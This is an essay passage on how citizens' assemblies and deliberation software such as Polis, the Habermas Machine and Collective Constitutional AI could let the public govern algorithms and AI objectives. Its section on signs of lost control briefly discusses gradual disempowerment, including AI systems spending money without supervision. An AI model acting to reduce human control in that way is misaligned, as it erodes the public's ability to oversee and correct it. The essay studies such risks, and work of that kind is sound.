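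The comparison with China has limits. Officials have filtered what ministers read for centuries, so the problem predates AI, and the eunuchs had ambitions that a search program lacks. Unlike a eunuch, software can also keep a complete record of what it left out, though the record helps only if someone reads it.

Niu also looked for evidence in ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. After a government had put more of its services online, a public database of AI failures was less likely to contain any incident from that country the following year. This could mean that digital administrations hide their failures better or, as Niu concedes, that they have fewer. The evidence is weak in either case, because the main result is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and a second version that is significant relies on only six countries.

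The cases that Niu describes are more persuasive than the statistics. The Dutch tax authority used software to flag parents who might be cheating on childcare benefits, and treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials could in theory review each file, but families flagged by the software found it almost impossible to clear their names. The Netherlands and Australia, where the Robodebt scheme ran, both score very highly for digital government, yet in both countries the harm built up for years before it became a national scandal.

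Niu proposes that systems list the documents they excluded, with a reason for each, so that reviewers can check whether one kind of evidence is repeatedly left out. For important decisions, the official would have to examine the evidence or write down her reasons before approving a draft, and would also see the best case against it. Niu admits that these steps take time. Organisations buy such software to save time, so he expects the safeguards to appear mainly where the law or a public contract requires them.

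### Signs that control is being lost or kept

A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a public is in control. A benefits office might receive few appeals because it makes few mistakes, or because claimants have given up. Investigators could tell the difference by redoing a random sample of decisions from the original evidence, including decisions nobody disputed. If they found many errors and few appeals, people would be losing their ability to contest decisions. Another bad sign would be the office repeatedly losing appeals on the same point without changing its rule.

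Reversibility is easier to test directly. The office could switch its software off for a week each year and see whether the staff can still decide claims. If nobody knows how, or if the supplier's contract prevents the office from taking its data elsewhere, the legislature's right to cancel the system is worth little. The test would also show how much the staff had come to depend on the software's drafts.

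Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking human control across a whole society by measuring the share of the economy that goes to AI as opposed to workers and owners, how many major company decisions are made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They would also measure how complicated laws have become, since people can't easily challenge a law they need AI to understand.

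None of these measures would settle the matter alone. Workers' share of national income could fall while voters kept firm control of the government, and elections could continue as usual while mattering less and less. A better test would be whether governments continue to do what most people want as they rely less on taxes from wages. The argument for gradual disempowerment would be considerably weaker if policy followed public opinion just as closely in the countries where that reliance had fallen furthest. It would be stronger if policy drifted from public opinion in those countries first, though researchers would have to rule out other causes.

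Observers could test whether the public can set a system's aims by checking whether the system's decisions change after a legislature changes those aims. For example, if parliament told the benefits office to look for unpaid entitlements as well as overpayments, claimants should start to receive money they hadn't known they were owed. This test works only if the public has decided what it wants, and nobody has asked the public about most algorithms. Some reformers would ask a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot.

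## How citizens' assemblies could decide what algorithms are for

The members of a citizens' assembly are chosen to reflect the population, and they hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Governments have convened such assemblies on abortion, climate policy and end-of-life care. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) cite an OECD count of almost 600 deliberations by randomly selected people in twenty years. They want assemblies to help govern AI too.

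### What experts can't settle

Suppose the benefits office has to choose the score above which its software flags a claim as suspicious. Its statisticians report that a low cut-off would stop 900 fraudulent claims a year and delay 3,000 honest ones, while a high cut-off would stop 500 and delay 600. They can check these figures, but their training doesn't equip them to decide whether stopping 400 more fraudulent claims is worth delaying the rent money of 2,400 more honest people. That is a choice between values, and the statisticians have no more right to make it than the claimants or the taxpayers.

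The philosopher Annette Zimmermann argues that good collective decisions about AI need this kind of judgement as well as technical knowledge. In *How to really democratize AI*, she wants the public involved before governments sign contracts for such systems. She notes that German states use police software from the American company Palantir under bland names that hide its origin, such as HessenData in Hesse. But she relies on journalists and activists, rather than a lottery, to bring the public in.

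The office could commission an opinion poll instead, but Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of what people want from AI regulation. Nearly eight in ten Americans think it is urgent for the government to pursue such regulation, but according to Rose (2026) in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, they disagree on how to do it and whom to trust with it. People who answer a poll question about the cut-off have probably never thought about it before, whereas an assembly gives its members time to do so.

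The economist Maximilian Kasy makes the choice of objective central to his 2025 book *The Means of Prediction*. He argues that whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy makes that choice. In his view, the important conflict is between those owners and everyone else, rather than between people and machines. He proposes that the people an algorithm affects should help choose its objective. A delivery company's couriers, for instance, would have a say in whether its software only minimises delivery times or also limits how fast they have to ride.

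Kasy's principle and a representative lottery can produce different assemblies. If 4 per cent of adults claim a benefit, an assembly of 100 that mirrors the population will include about four claimants. Organisers could reserve more seats for them, but would have to decide who counts as affected, and taxpayers would say they are affected too.

### From the lottery to the official reply

An assembly starts with a lottery. To recruit for a European Union panel in 2026, the Sortition Foundation and local partners knocked on doors in 150 randomly selected places across all the member states. According to Mehr Demokratie's *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy* (2026), the organisers then drew a group from those interested that reflected the EU's population in gender, education, occupation and the mix of town and country.

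This balancing matters because small random samples are uneven. If organisers picked 150 people purely at random, a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population would have no members in the assembly about one time in twenty. With 60 people, it would have none about three times in ten.

Organisers can balance a panel only on the traits they record. People who agree to give up three weekends for politics probably like politics more than their neighbours do. A panel could have the right number of farmers and still include no farmers who think the EU is a waste of time. Paying members and covering their travel and childcare helps people who can't afford to come, but it does less for those who distrust whoever invites them.

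The members then hear evidence. An assembly on the benefits software might question a fraud investigator, a lawyer for claimants, an independent statistician and the supplier. Because the choice of speakers can decide the result, careful organisers ask an advisory board drawn from opposing sides to approve the list.

Members work mostly in small groups, often of about ten, each with a facilitator who stops confident members from doing all the talking. The groups draft recommendations, exchange drafts and revise them, and then the whole assembly votes. The authority that convened the assembly then replies, ideally stating which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects the others.

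### Panels and polls on AI

The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience met from September to November 2026, twice in Brussels and once online. About 150 people from all 27 EU member states considered how to strengthen democratic life. Their 23 recommendations went to Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, and their discussions covered AI and safe social media among many other subjects, according to the Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*.

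Information and technology was one of the panel's four priority areas. According to CaleaEuropeana.ro's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*, the panel called for reliable information, safe online spaces and media education to help people recognise manipulation. Almost nobody would object to these aims, but they don't specify which criteria a feed should use to rank posts. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission will use the recommendations to inform its work on democratic resilience. The panel finished on 22 November, so it is too early to know what effect they will have.

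An earlier EU panel, on hatred, was more specific. In May 2024 its 150 members made 21 recommendations, according to Agence Europe's *Combatting hatred, 150 citizens made 21 recommendations to European Commission*. One was to oblige social media companies to adapt their algorithms to display a broader range of opinions (*21 ideas against hatred*), which comes close to choosing an objective for recommender systems. The members were entitled to want more varied feeds, but whether such feeds would reduce hatred is a factual question, and the 2020 Facebook experiment that showed people fewer like-minded sources gives little reason to expect that they would.

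Belgium held a panel entirely on AI in early 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends to describe what they wanted from AI in Europe. EU negotiators had agreed on the content of the AI Act the previous December, so the panel came too late to influence what the law said. It could still influence how governments applied the law or what they did next.

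Canada's assemblies on democratic expression recommended a digital services regulator, an ombudsperson and transparency in algorithmic decisions, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* summarises. A government bill introduced in 2024 would have created a regulator and an ombudsperson for online safety, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

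Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab uses a different method, the deliberative poll. Participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the same questionnaire again. Researchers measure how opinions changed instead of asking the group to agree on recommendations.

The lab has run several for Meta. The first, in 2022, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Two later ones dealt with AI chatbots and agents. In *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025), Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, puts their combined size at 1,500 people from six countries, though other accounts give a higher figure. She reports that participants were open to many uses of chatbots as long as people were properly informed. Because of her position, she has an interest in the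 method's success.

Deliberation can change opinions a great deal. In 2019, Siu, James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Dallas for a weekend of deliberation. The share of Republicans there who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States legally fell from 79 per cent to 40 per cent. This was a poll on national politics, so it doesn't show that opinions on AI would move as far, but people's views on chatbots are probably less settled than their views on immigration.

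### Tang's case and the Citizens' Track

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, draws on her experience of using deliberation in government. In The Business Times' *Want to solve deepfakes?*, she compares social media to a fire that can keep campers warm or burn down the forest. In March 2024, her ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about online fraud, including adverts with faked videos of celebrities. About 450 of those who responded then deliberated online in small groups. That July, parliament passed a law requiring advertising platforms to disclose who paid for an advert.

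This case is promising because a law followed within months. However, the ministry already wanted to act against fraud, so it might have proposed something similar anyway. Almost everyone also wants fewer fraudulent adverts, just as they want less spam. The assembly had to choose a remedy, whereas an assembly on news feeds would have to reconcile people who want different things.

Tang also wants global deliberation. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, she told Wojciech Zaremba, a founder of OpenAI, that it would need several levels, from local to worldwide. The global assembly that she, Hélène Landemore and Andrew Sorota proposed in 2023 would agree on a universal bill of rights for AI. Local assemblies would then write policies for their own countries, with the United Nations as convener.

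In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Tang propose that such an assembly could also act as a trusted witness in the AI race. They compare the race to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. Nobody prefers the hare, and a hunter settles for it only if he stops trusting the others. On this view, AI companies and governments would slow down if they could be sure that their rivals would too. Inspectors could check what each company was doing, but rivals may not believe the results because the companies hire the inspectors and define the risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore want the witness to be an assembly that is independent of companies and governments.

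That trust is the weak point. The American and Chinese governments would both have to believe the assembly was independent, and a government that can punish its citizens for what they say could pressure the members it sent. The comparison also assumes that nobody prefers the hare, but a company that expects to win the race and keep the profits may well prefer it.

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to build public deliberation into international AI governance. Communities would hold their own assemblies, which would inform local decisions and contribute to a global deliberation. In July 2026, the campaign launched a white paper alongside events in Geneva and published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum. By September it was designing a toolkit for community assemblies. Its listed supporters are mostly charities, universities and research institutes.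 Governments have not yet promised to act on what the assemblies say.

A global assembly chosen by lottery is at least possible. Organisers of a 2021 climate assembly used population data to choose 100 places around the world, then recruited one member from each. *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a permanent successor that was to begin with climate and could later take up AI.

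### Whether anyone has to listen

The most common complaint about assemblies is that governments ignore them. In the EU, assemblies' recommendations serve as material for policy, but handing them to the Commission does not create new rules, according to iDNES.cz's *Debata Evropské komise o budoucnosti EU není jen pro politiky* (2026). In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter". His government then dropped or weakened many of them, and in 2021 the members rated its response a little over 3 out of 10.

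Governments can make a stronger commitment in advance. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave. Companies could ignore them, but the federal government would buy only models trained to follow one of the three. This would give the council real influence without making it a legislature, although a company with few government customers would lose few sales by refusing.

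Organisers can also control an assembly by choosing its question. The Commission had its 2026 panel discuss democratic resilience, a subject that followed from a policy it had already announced. Members chose their priorities at the first session, and one was unflattering to institutions: narrowing the gap between them and citizens. But members couldn't have chosen a different subject. Meta asked its forums about chatbots' openness with users, their cultural sensitivity and how long they keep data, but not about whether Meta's feeds should maximise engagement.

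Frazier would let any member of the public submit a constitution if 100,000 people signed it, so that officials and companies would not control all the options. A similar rule could let the public add questions. His plan is weaker on evidence, because experts from government and industry would write the training material and their critics would have no guaranteed place.

Assemblies are also slow. The EU panel took six months from the first knock on a door to the final vote. Landemore accepts that a full global process might take too long and, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three stages. Within months, AI assistants would ask hundreds of millions of their users what they want from the technology and produce a draft. Smaller groups would revise it in live online discussions, and citizens' assemblies around the world could then ratify or replace it.

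Landemore's first stage is quick because it leaves out deliberation between people. It would also miss everyone who doesn't use an assistant, and the companies being governed would run it. She concedes much of this, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected the exclusion. This is not very reassuring, since the correction took more than a century in some countries.

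A better reply is that objectives change more slowly than software. The benefits office might replace its model every year and still face the same choice between stopping fraud and delaying honest claims. Once an assembly had decided how many honest claims the office may delay for each fraud it stops, it would not need to meet again for each new version. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that AI governance has several functions and that assemblies may not suit all of them. Nobody should wait for an assembly to decide whether to shut down a malfunctioning system. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* counts some delay as an advantage, because it gives people time to consider safety.

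Companies may also use deliberation to improve their image. In 2023, OpenAI funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to try out ways of gathering public input. Landemore advised the programme and says it never came close to what the company's reach could support. Anthropic tested a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write, but in January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude written by a small internal team with some outside advice.

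These examples suggest that a company will rarely let the public make a decision that could cost it much, though they don't prove bad faith, since companies often abandon experiments. Even Siu, who works with several of these companies, writes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough". A more convincing forum would let its members choose between objectives with known costs to the company, and the company would promise beforehand to publish the result and adopt it for a fixed period.

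### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a deeper objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), which would apply even if an assembly were perfectly balanced and the government always followed its recommendations. Suppose 100 people spend three weekends on the benefits software and vote 70 to 30 for the high cut-off, and the government adopts it for that reason. Everybody else has to accept a rule they took no part in discussing. Lafont calls this blind deference, because they must obey decisions that other people made and that they cannot control. They are much like the clerk who confirms every loan score, except that they defer to strangers instead of an algorithm.

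Defenders of assemblies usually reply that the members are people like us, so they decide as we would if we had the time. Lafont thinks the two parts of this reply conflict. An assembly's members start out with opinions similar to the public's, but the more deliberation changes those opinions, the less the assembly reflects what the public thinks. By the end of the weekend in Dallas, for example, a Republican at home who still held the majority view on immigration was represented by Republicans who mostly didn't hold it.

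A person who wasn't in the room can't assume that she would have changed her mind with the members, either. Some of them hold political views she opposes, and in the benefits assembly, 30 members heard all the evidence and still voted against the majority. At an election she can at least choose a party that shares her values and vote against it next time, but assembly members never face the voters.

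Estlund's point about experts also applies to the assembly's members, so the fact that they have become better informed doesn't show that the public should defer to them. If knowing more about benefits software gave people the right to decide, the statisticians would have a stronger claim than the assembly.

Lafont also thinks bypassing public debate leaves public opinion unchanged. In 2004, an assembly of 160 people in the Canadian province of British Columbia spent most of a year studying voting systems and recommended a new one almost unanimously. In a referendum the next year, 57.7 per cent of voters supported it, just short of the 60 per cent required. At a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39 per cent, so the members' conviction evidently hadn't spread to the public they were supposed to represent.

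She would still hold assemblies, but would use them to prompt public debate rather than settle it. If an assembly on news feeds reached a conclusion that most of the public rejected, campaigners could cite it to press for a wider debate, and everyone could examine the reasons that had persuaded the assembly's members. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* similarly argues that research on AI and democracy should focus on lasting publics rather than temporary ones chosen by lot.

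### Landemore's defence

Landemore, who teaches political theory at Yale, would give assemblies far more power than Lafont would. Her book *Politics Without Politicians* proposes replacing elected politicians with people chosen by lot, whose recommendations would feed into legislation, go to a referendum or become law.

She compares assemblies with elections as they are, rather than with a public that debates everything. Most voters have never discussed most of the laws that bind them, so they already defer to politicians. She argues that elections favour confident and wealthy candidates, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance of serving. She also cites research showing that policy follows the preferences of the rich more closely than those of the majority.

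That chance would be tiny. If a country of 50 million adults held ten assemblies of 150 people every year, it would fill 90,000 seats over sixty years, enough for about one adult in 550. *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review of the book in The Nation, objects that Landemore's proposals would disempower ordinary people as surely as politicians. Everyone has a vote at every election, even though a single vote has little effect on the result.

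Landemore's stronger reply is that deference need not be blind. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she argues that assemblies should work in public view and that other citizens should be able to send them proposals, start their own initiatives and demand a referendum. Someone who can follow the argument, take part in it and challenge the result has much more control than the bank clerk.

Ireland provides the best evidence for this. An assembly of 99 citizens and a judge met in 2016 and 2017 and recommended ending the country's near-total ban on abortion. After a national campaign, about two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. The assembly helped make a divisive question manageable, and voters made the final decision. But Lafont's argument also supports this arrangement, in which an assembly persuades the public instead of deciding for it.

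No country could hold a referendum on every cut-off in every benefits office. For most algorithms, people will have to defer to somebody, and at present that is often a manager or a supplier whose choice they have never heard about. An assembly that publishes its reasons would improve on this, even by Lafont's standard, if an elected minister then made the decision and answered for it. The decision could lapse after two years unless the legislature renewed it, which would give people who disagreed with the assembly a regular chance to change the result. The case for letting the whole electorate decide is much stronger on the larger question of whether the state should score claimants at all.

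## How software is used to support public deliberation

A citizens' assembly rarely seats more than a few hundred people, but online software can let thousands take part. Nobody can read everything that thousands of people write, so the software has to condense it, and somebody has to decide how the software does this.

### How Polis ranks statements

Polis is an open-source program for online consultations. An organiser, such as a city council, chooses a topic and writes a few opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit short statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to one another, which makes it harder to start a quarrel.

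The software ignores the wording of the statements and analyses only the votes. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the program they developed does this:

1. It puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreeing counts as 1, disagreeing as −1 and passing as 0. Most people vote on only some of the statements, so the software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
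2. It reduces the table to two dimensions. It finds the two combinations of statements that best capture how participants differ, and uses them as the axes of a map. People who vote alike usually end up close together.
3. It divides the people on the map into between two and five groups.
4. It estimates what share of each group agrees with each statement, then multiplies the shares together. The statements with the highest products are the ones it presents as common ground.

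Suppose one group has 80 per cent of the voters and the other 20 per cent. This example leaves out a small adjustment Polis makes when a statement has few votes.

| Statement | Agreement in large group | Agreement in small group | Agreement overall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 30% | 78% | 0.27 |
| Y | 65% | 60% | 64% | 0.39 |

X would easily win an ordinary vote, but Polis ranks Y higher. Polis multiplies the groups' agreement rates without accounting for group size, so a fifth of the voters count for as much as the other four-fifths. This reflects a value judgement that being acceptable to every group matters more than pleasing the most people. That judgement is easy to defend when a majority keeps outvoting the same minority, but much harder when the small group is landlords protecting a tax break.

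The result also depends on how many groups the software finds, even if no votes change. Suppose it splits the large group in two because its members disagree about something else, although both halves vote the same way on X and Y. The products are then nearly tied, at 0.24 for X and 0.25 for Y. If it splits the large group in three, X wins by 0.22 to 0.16.

The grouping is therefore important, but Grossi (2026) raises technical doubts about it in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*. He notes that the standard method Polis uses to draw its map was not designed for yes-or-no data, and he thinks it isn't obvious that Polis's way of forming groups suits deliberation.

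### Uber in Taiwan and two consultations in Finland

In 2015, volunteers in Taiwan used Polis to consult people on whether and how Uber should operate there. The consultation was part of vTaiwan, a public process for discussing new regulations. Close to 2,000 people took part, including taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. The organisers removed unclear, irrelevant and repetitive statements, which left 98. The software dropped people who had cast fewer than seven votes, which left 1,238 participants.

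The software found one group that favoured Uber and another that opposed it. Both groups wanted safe rides, fair regulation and compulsory liability insurance for drivers. The wording of statements affected whether people agreed with them. Opponents of Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but they didn't dispute that taxi services could improve.

The map captured only about 28 per cent of the variation in how people voted, so people who sat close together on it could still disagree about a lot. vTaiwan also held face-to-face talks after the voting and before any law was passed, so the government's eventual decisions can't be attributed to the software alone.

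Finland's innovation fund, Sitra, used Polis for a much larger consultation on the direction of the country. A Bertelsmann Stiftung press release dates it to 2024, but Sitra's *What do you think, Finland?* says it ran for four weeks from 15 September 2023. About 18,000 people took part. The software divided them into "reformers" and "preservers", who agreed on up to 40 per cent of the statements. Both groups supported promoting exercise and sustainable consumption, but they disagreed about racism, free speech and drug policy.

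Some of this agreement was probably easy to reach, since hardly anyone opposes exercise. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) notes more generally that widely approved statements may not be the ones that matter most to the discussion. In a consultation on the benefits office's software, nearly everyone would agree that it should stop fraud and pay honest claims promptly, but neither statement would help the office decide where to set the cut-off.

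A second Finnish consultation, in September 2025, was about AI in public services. Sitra's *Summary* reports that 6,429 people cast 352,929 votes. Of the participants the software could group, it placed 81 per cent in an "AI-cautious" group and 19 per cent in an "AI-positive" one. Both groups wanted a person to review, explain and take responsibility for decisions made with AI (91 and 88 per cent agreed, and multiplying these shares gives 0.80). They differed more on whether AI could help assess who needs health care if a person made the final decision. This was acceptable to 89 per cent of the AI-positive group and 52 per cent of the AI-cautious group, a product of 0.46.

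A data analyst then regrouped the participants by another method and found that 38 per cent were optimists, 38 per cent were sceptics, and 24 per cent used AI but wanted strong controls. A minister might conclude from the first analysis alone that fewer than one participant in five was enthusiastic about AI, and from the second alone that nearly two in five were. Neither figure describes Finns in general, because Sitra did not try to recruit a representative sample, and more than a thousand people voted only once.

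### The Habermas Machine

Polis can only rank statements that somebody has written, and the best compromise may not be among them. Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that uses language models to write one, and published their experiments in *Science* in 2024. They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people reach mutual understanding by reasoning together. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, several of whom built the system, explain how a session works:

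1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts a number of statements that might express the group's common ground. It might write 32 of them.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings as if counting votes in an election. The people then rank the leading drafts themselves.
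5. Each person criticises the winning statement. The models use the criticisms to produce revised statements, and the group votes again.

The researchers trained the models with 2,110 people from an online research platform in the UK, and compared the AI's statements with ones written by human mediators. A session on one question took about 15 minutes. More than 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). That is a modest lead, since 50 per cent would be a tie, but the software took seconds rather than the minutes the human mediators needed. The groups were also less divided afterwards.

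The researchers repeated the experiment with a sample that matched the UK population and got similar results. This is useful evidence, but it comes from the team that built the system.

Before the critiques, the statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. Afterward, they gave the minority more than its share, perhaps because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it. As with Polis, somebody has to choose how much weight a minority gets, and the designers can change it. Several rules were tried in an earlier version of the system, including one that considered only the most dissatisfied member.

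Some critics object to the goal of agreement itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises a 2025 argument by Volpe that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas never said deliberation should aim at consensus. In *Computing consensus* (2026), the anthropologist Janet Connor makes a similar complaint about Polis, which she thinks produces "illusions of consensus". She quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association that tried Polis once and gave it up. He saw no connection between the statements Polis presented as consensus, and he thought people could reach a real consensus only by talking in person.

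This criticism partly applies to the Habermas Machine too, because its participants never speak to one another. They send their opinions to the software and get a paragraph back, which five people may accept without having persuaded each other. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of mediation may do little to build trust or empathy, though they think people may be more honest when the rest of the group isn't judging them. Whether the lack of contact matters probably depends on the task. Neighbours who have to share a building may have more need to learn to trust each other than a committee agreeing on the text of a leaflet.

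*Habermolt* (2026) points out that people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would let busy people take part, but they would be deferring to a program about their own opinions.

### Public principles for a language model

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to ask the public how an AI assistant should behave. Anthropic already used its own constitution to train its models to choose between possible answers. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults helped to write an alternative constitution. The sample reflected the population by age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.

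The participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything irrelevant. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way of reporting anything. A statement could get into the constitution only if the share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the other group that agreed, was at least 0.723. Neither share can exceed 1, so at least 72.3 per cent of each group had to agree.

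*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. It is a demanding kind, since the larger group couldn't impose a principle that most of the smaller group rejected. A bigger problem is that the method leaves out whatever the groups disagree about. It also doesn't settle what the model should do when two popular principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm, conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge leaving such trade-offs to the model.

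About half of the ideas in the public constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, and the models performed about equally well on tests of mathematics, language and helpfulness. The model trained on the public constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard bias test, including disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, this model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer.

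These differences fit the two constitutions, but the researchers could not directly measure how closely a model followed its principles. More than a year later, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had investigated whether such models follow particular principles. Without such a test, the public can't tell whether a company has adopted its principles or only published them.

Sitra has since tried something similar for public services. It turned the results of its 2025 consultation into a rulebook that developers can use to train language models, and hopes this will eventually lead to a model that follows citizens' views.

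### The OECD and Bertelsmann review

Most governments that use AI in consultations have less ambitious aims. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, reviewed 50 cases from 22 countries and identified nine kinds of use. The most common are analysing what people write, answering their questions and translating, according to the foundation's press release in Vietnam Investment Review (2026). People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation* mentions a chatbot in Bogotá that gives residents access to services and collects their opinions, and a tool in Derry that helps facilitators find common ground.

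In Cambridge, England, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse written responses to a consultation in 2024, but this doesn't show that the analysis was as accurate as before. To check, officials would have to read a sample of the responses themselves and see what the tool had missed. Fifty selected cases can show what governments have tried, but not how often such projects work.

Faster analysis also won't help if nobody acts on it. The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* says that consultations often have little connection to policy decisions and that people may hear nothing about the results. The press release adds that governments may lack AI expertise and come to depend on proprietary systems, whose code the supplier controls.

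### Who controls the discussion

If software decides which opinions people see and how to summarise them, whoever builds it may gain control that the public was supposed to have. Gelauff (2026) gives this objection some support in *It Takes Three to Converse*, which examines 119 Polis consultations with at least 100 participants each. In consultations where new statements kept coming in, the typical participant voted on only 15 per cent of the available statements, so the order in which the software showed them mattered a great deal.

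Polis is designed to show participants statements that others agree with more often. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported gets 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar one that everyone opposed, and after thirty votes it gets 961 times the weight. This saves people from wasting time on bad ideas, but an unpopular statement may almost disappear before anyone can defend it. From March 2025 to July 2026, a bug gave every statement the same chance of being shown.

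The number of groups can also depend on the order in which votes arrived, because Polis starts each recalculation from its previous result. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone and got a different answer in 42 of 112 consultations, usually a higher one. He doesn't claim that his numbers are better, but as the example of X and Y showed, an extra group or two can change which statement counts as common ground.

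The organisers have at least as much influence as the software's builders. They choose the topic, the first statements and the people to invite. Across Gelauff's consultations, they rejected about 45 per cent of participants' statements, though the share was far lower in a typical consultation. Small and colleagues admit that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators".

Human facilitators also steer discussions and write summaries, and they rarely leave a complete record of how they did it. Software can be easier to check. Gelauff could find the bug because Polis's code is public, and he could recalculate the groups because organisers had published the votes. Open code and data therefore answer part of the objection, but nobody can fully reproduce the groups that Polis reported without records of what each participant saw and when organisers changed the settings. Gelauff recommends that the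 software keep these records, which would answer more of the objection.

Publishing the rules for moderation helps too, but it doesn't give the public control over the agenda. Before *What do you think about AI, Finland?* began, Sitra announced that it would accept no more than 200 new statements and would reject any that were off topic or "clearly incorrect". Participants wanted to say more about how AI affects society and democracy, but the organisers rejected many of these statements to keep the focus on public services. Their reason was sensible, but their choice of topic still influenced what the public could say.

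Organisers can also analyse the votes in more than one way and publish every version, as Sitra did with its two sets of groups. A conclusion that holds up under several methods deserves more trust than one that depends on a single method. In a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, cited by Gelauff, people felt better represented by a summary based on voting theory than by one from Polis. Nobody appears to have tested whether officials make different decisions when they see several analyses.

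Participants using the Habermas Machine can criticise its summary and vote on it, a safeguard that Polis lacks. This works for five people, who can remember what they wrote and check whether the summary reflects it. If the software summarised 1,000 opinions, no participant could tell whether it had ignored some or made others up. It might also produce a summary so bland that everyone would accept it.

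Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The software would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statement at every stage and see where their own view was left out. The researchers also suggest using other AI systems to look for errors, and letting people see and correct the rankings the software predicted for them. These ideas are good but untested in large public deliberations.

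Predicted rankings need particular care because they stand in for votes. Language models may be less accurate about people who write in dialect or struggle to express themselves, and these people could lose their influence on which drafts the group sees if the predictions are wrong. Before relying on such a system, a government could ask people from different backgrounds to rank the drafts themselves and check whether the predictions are equally accurate for all of them.
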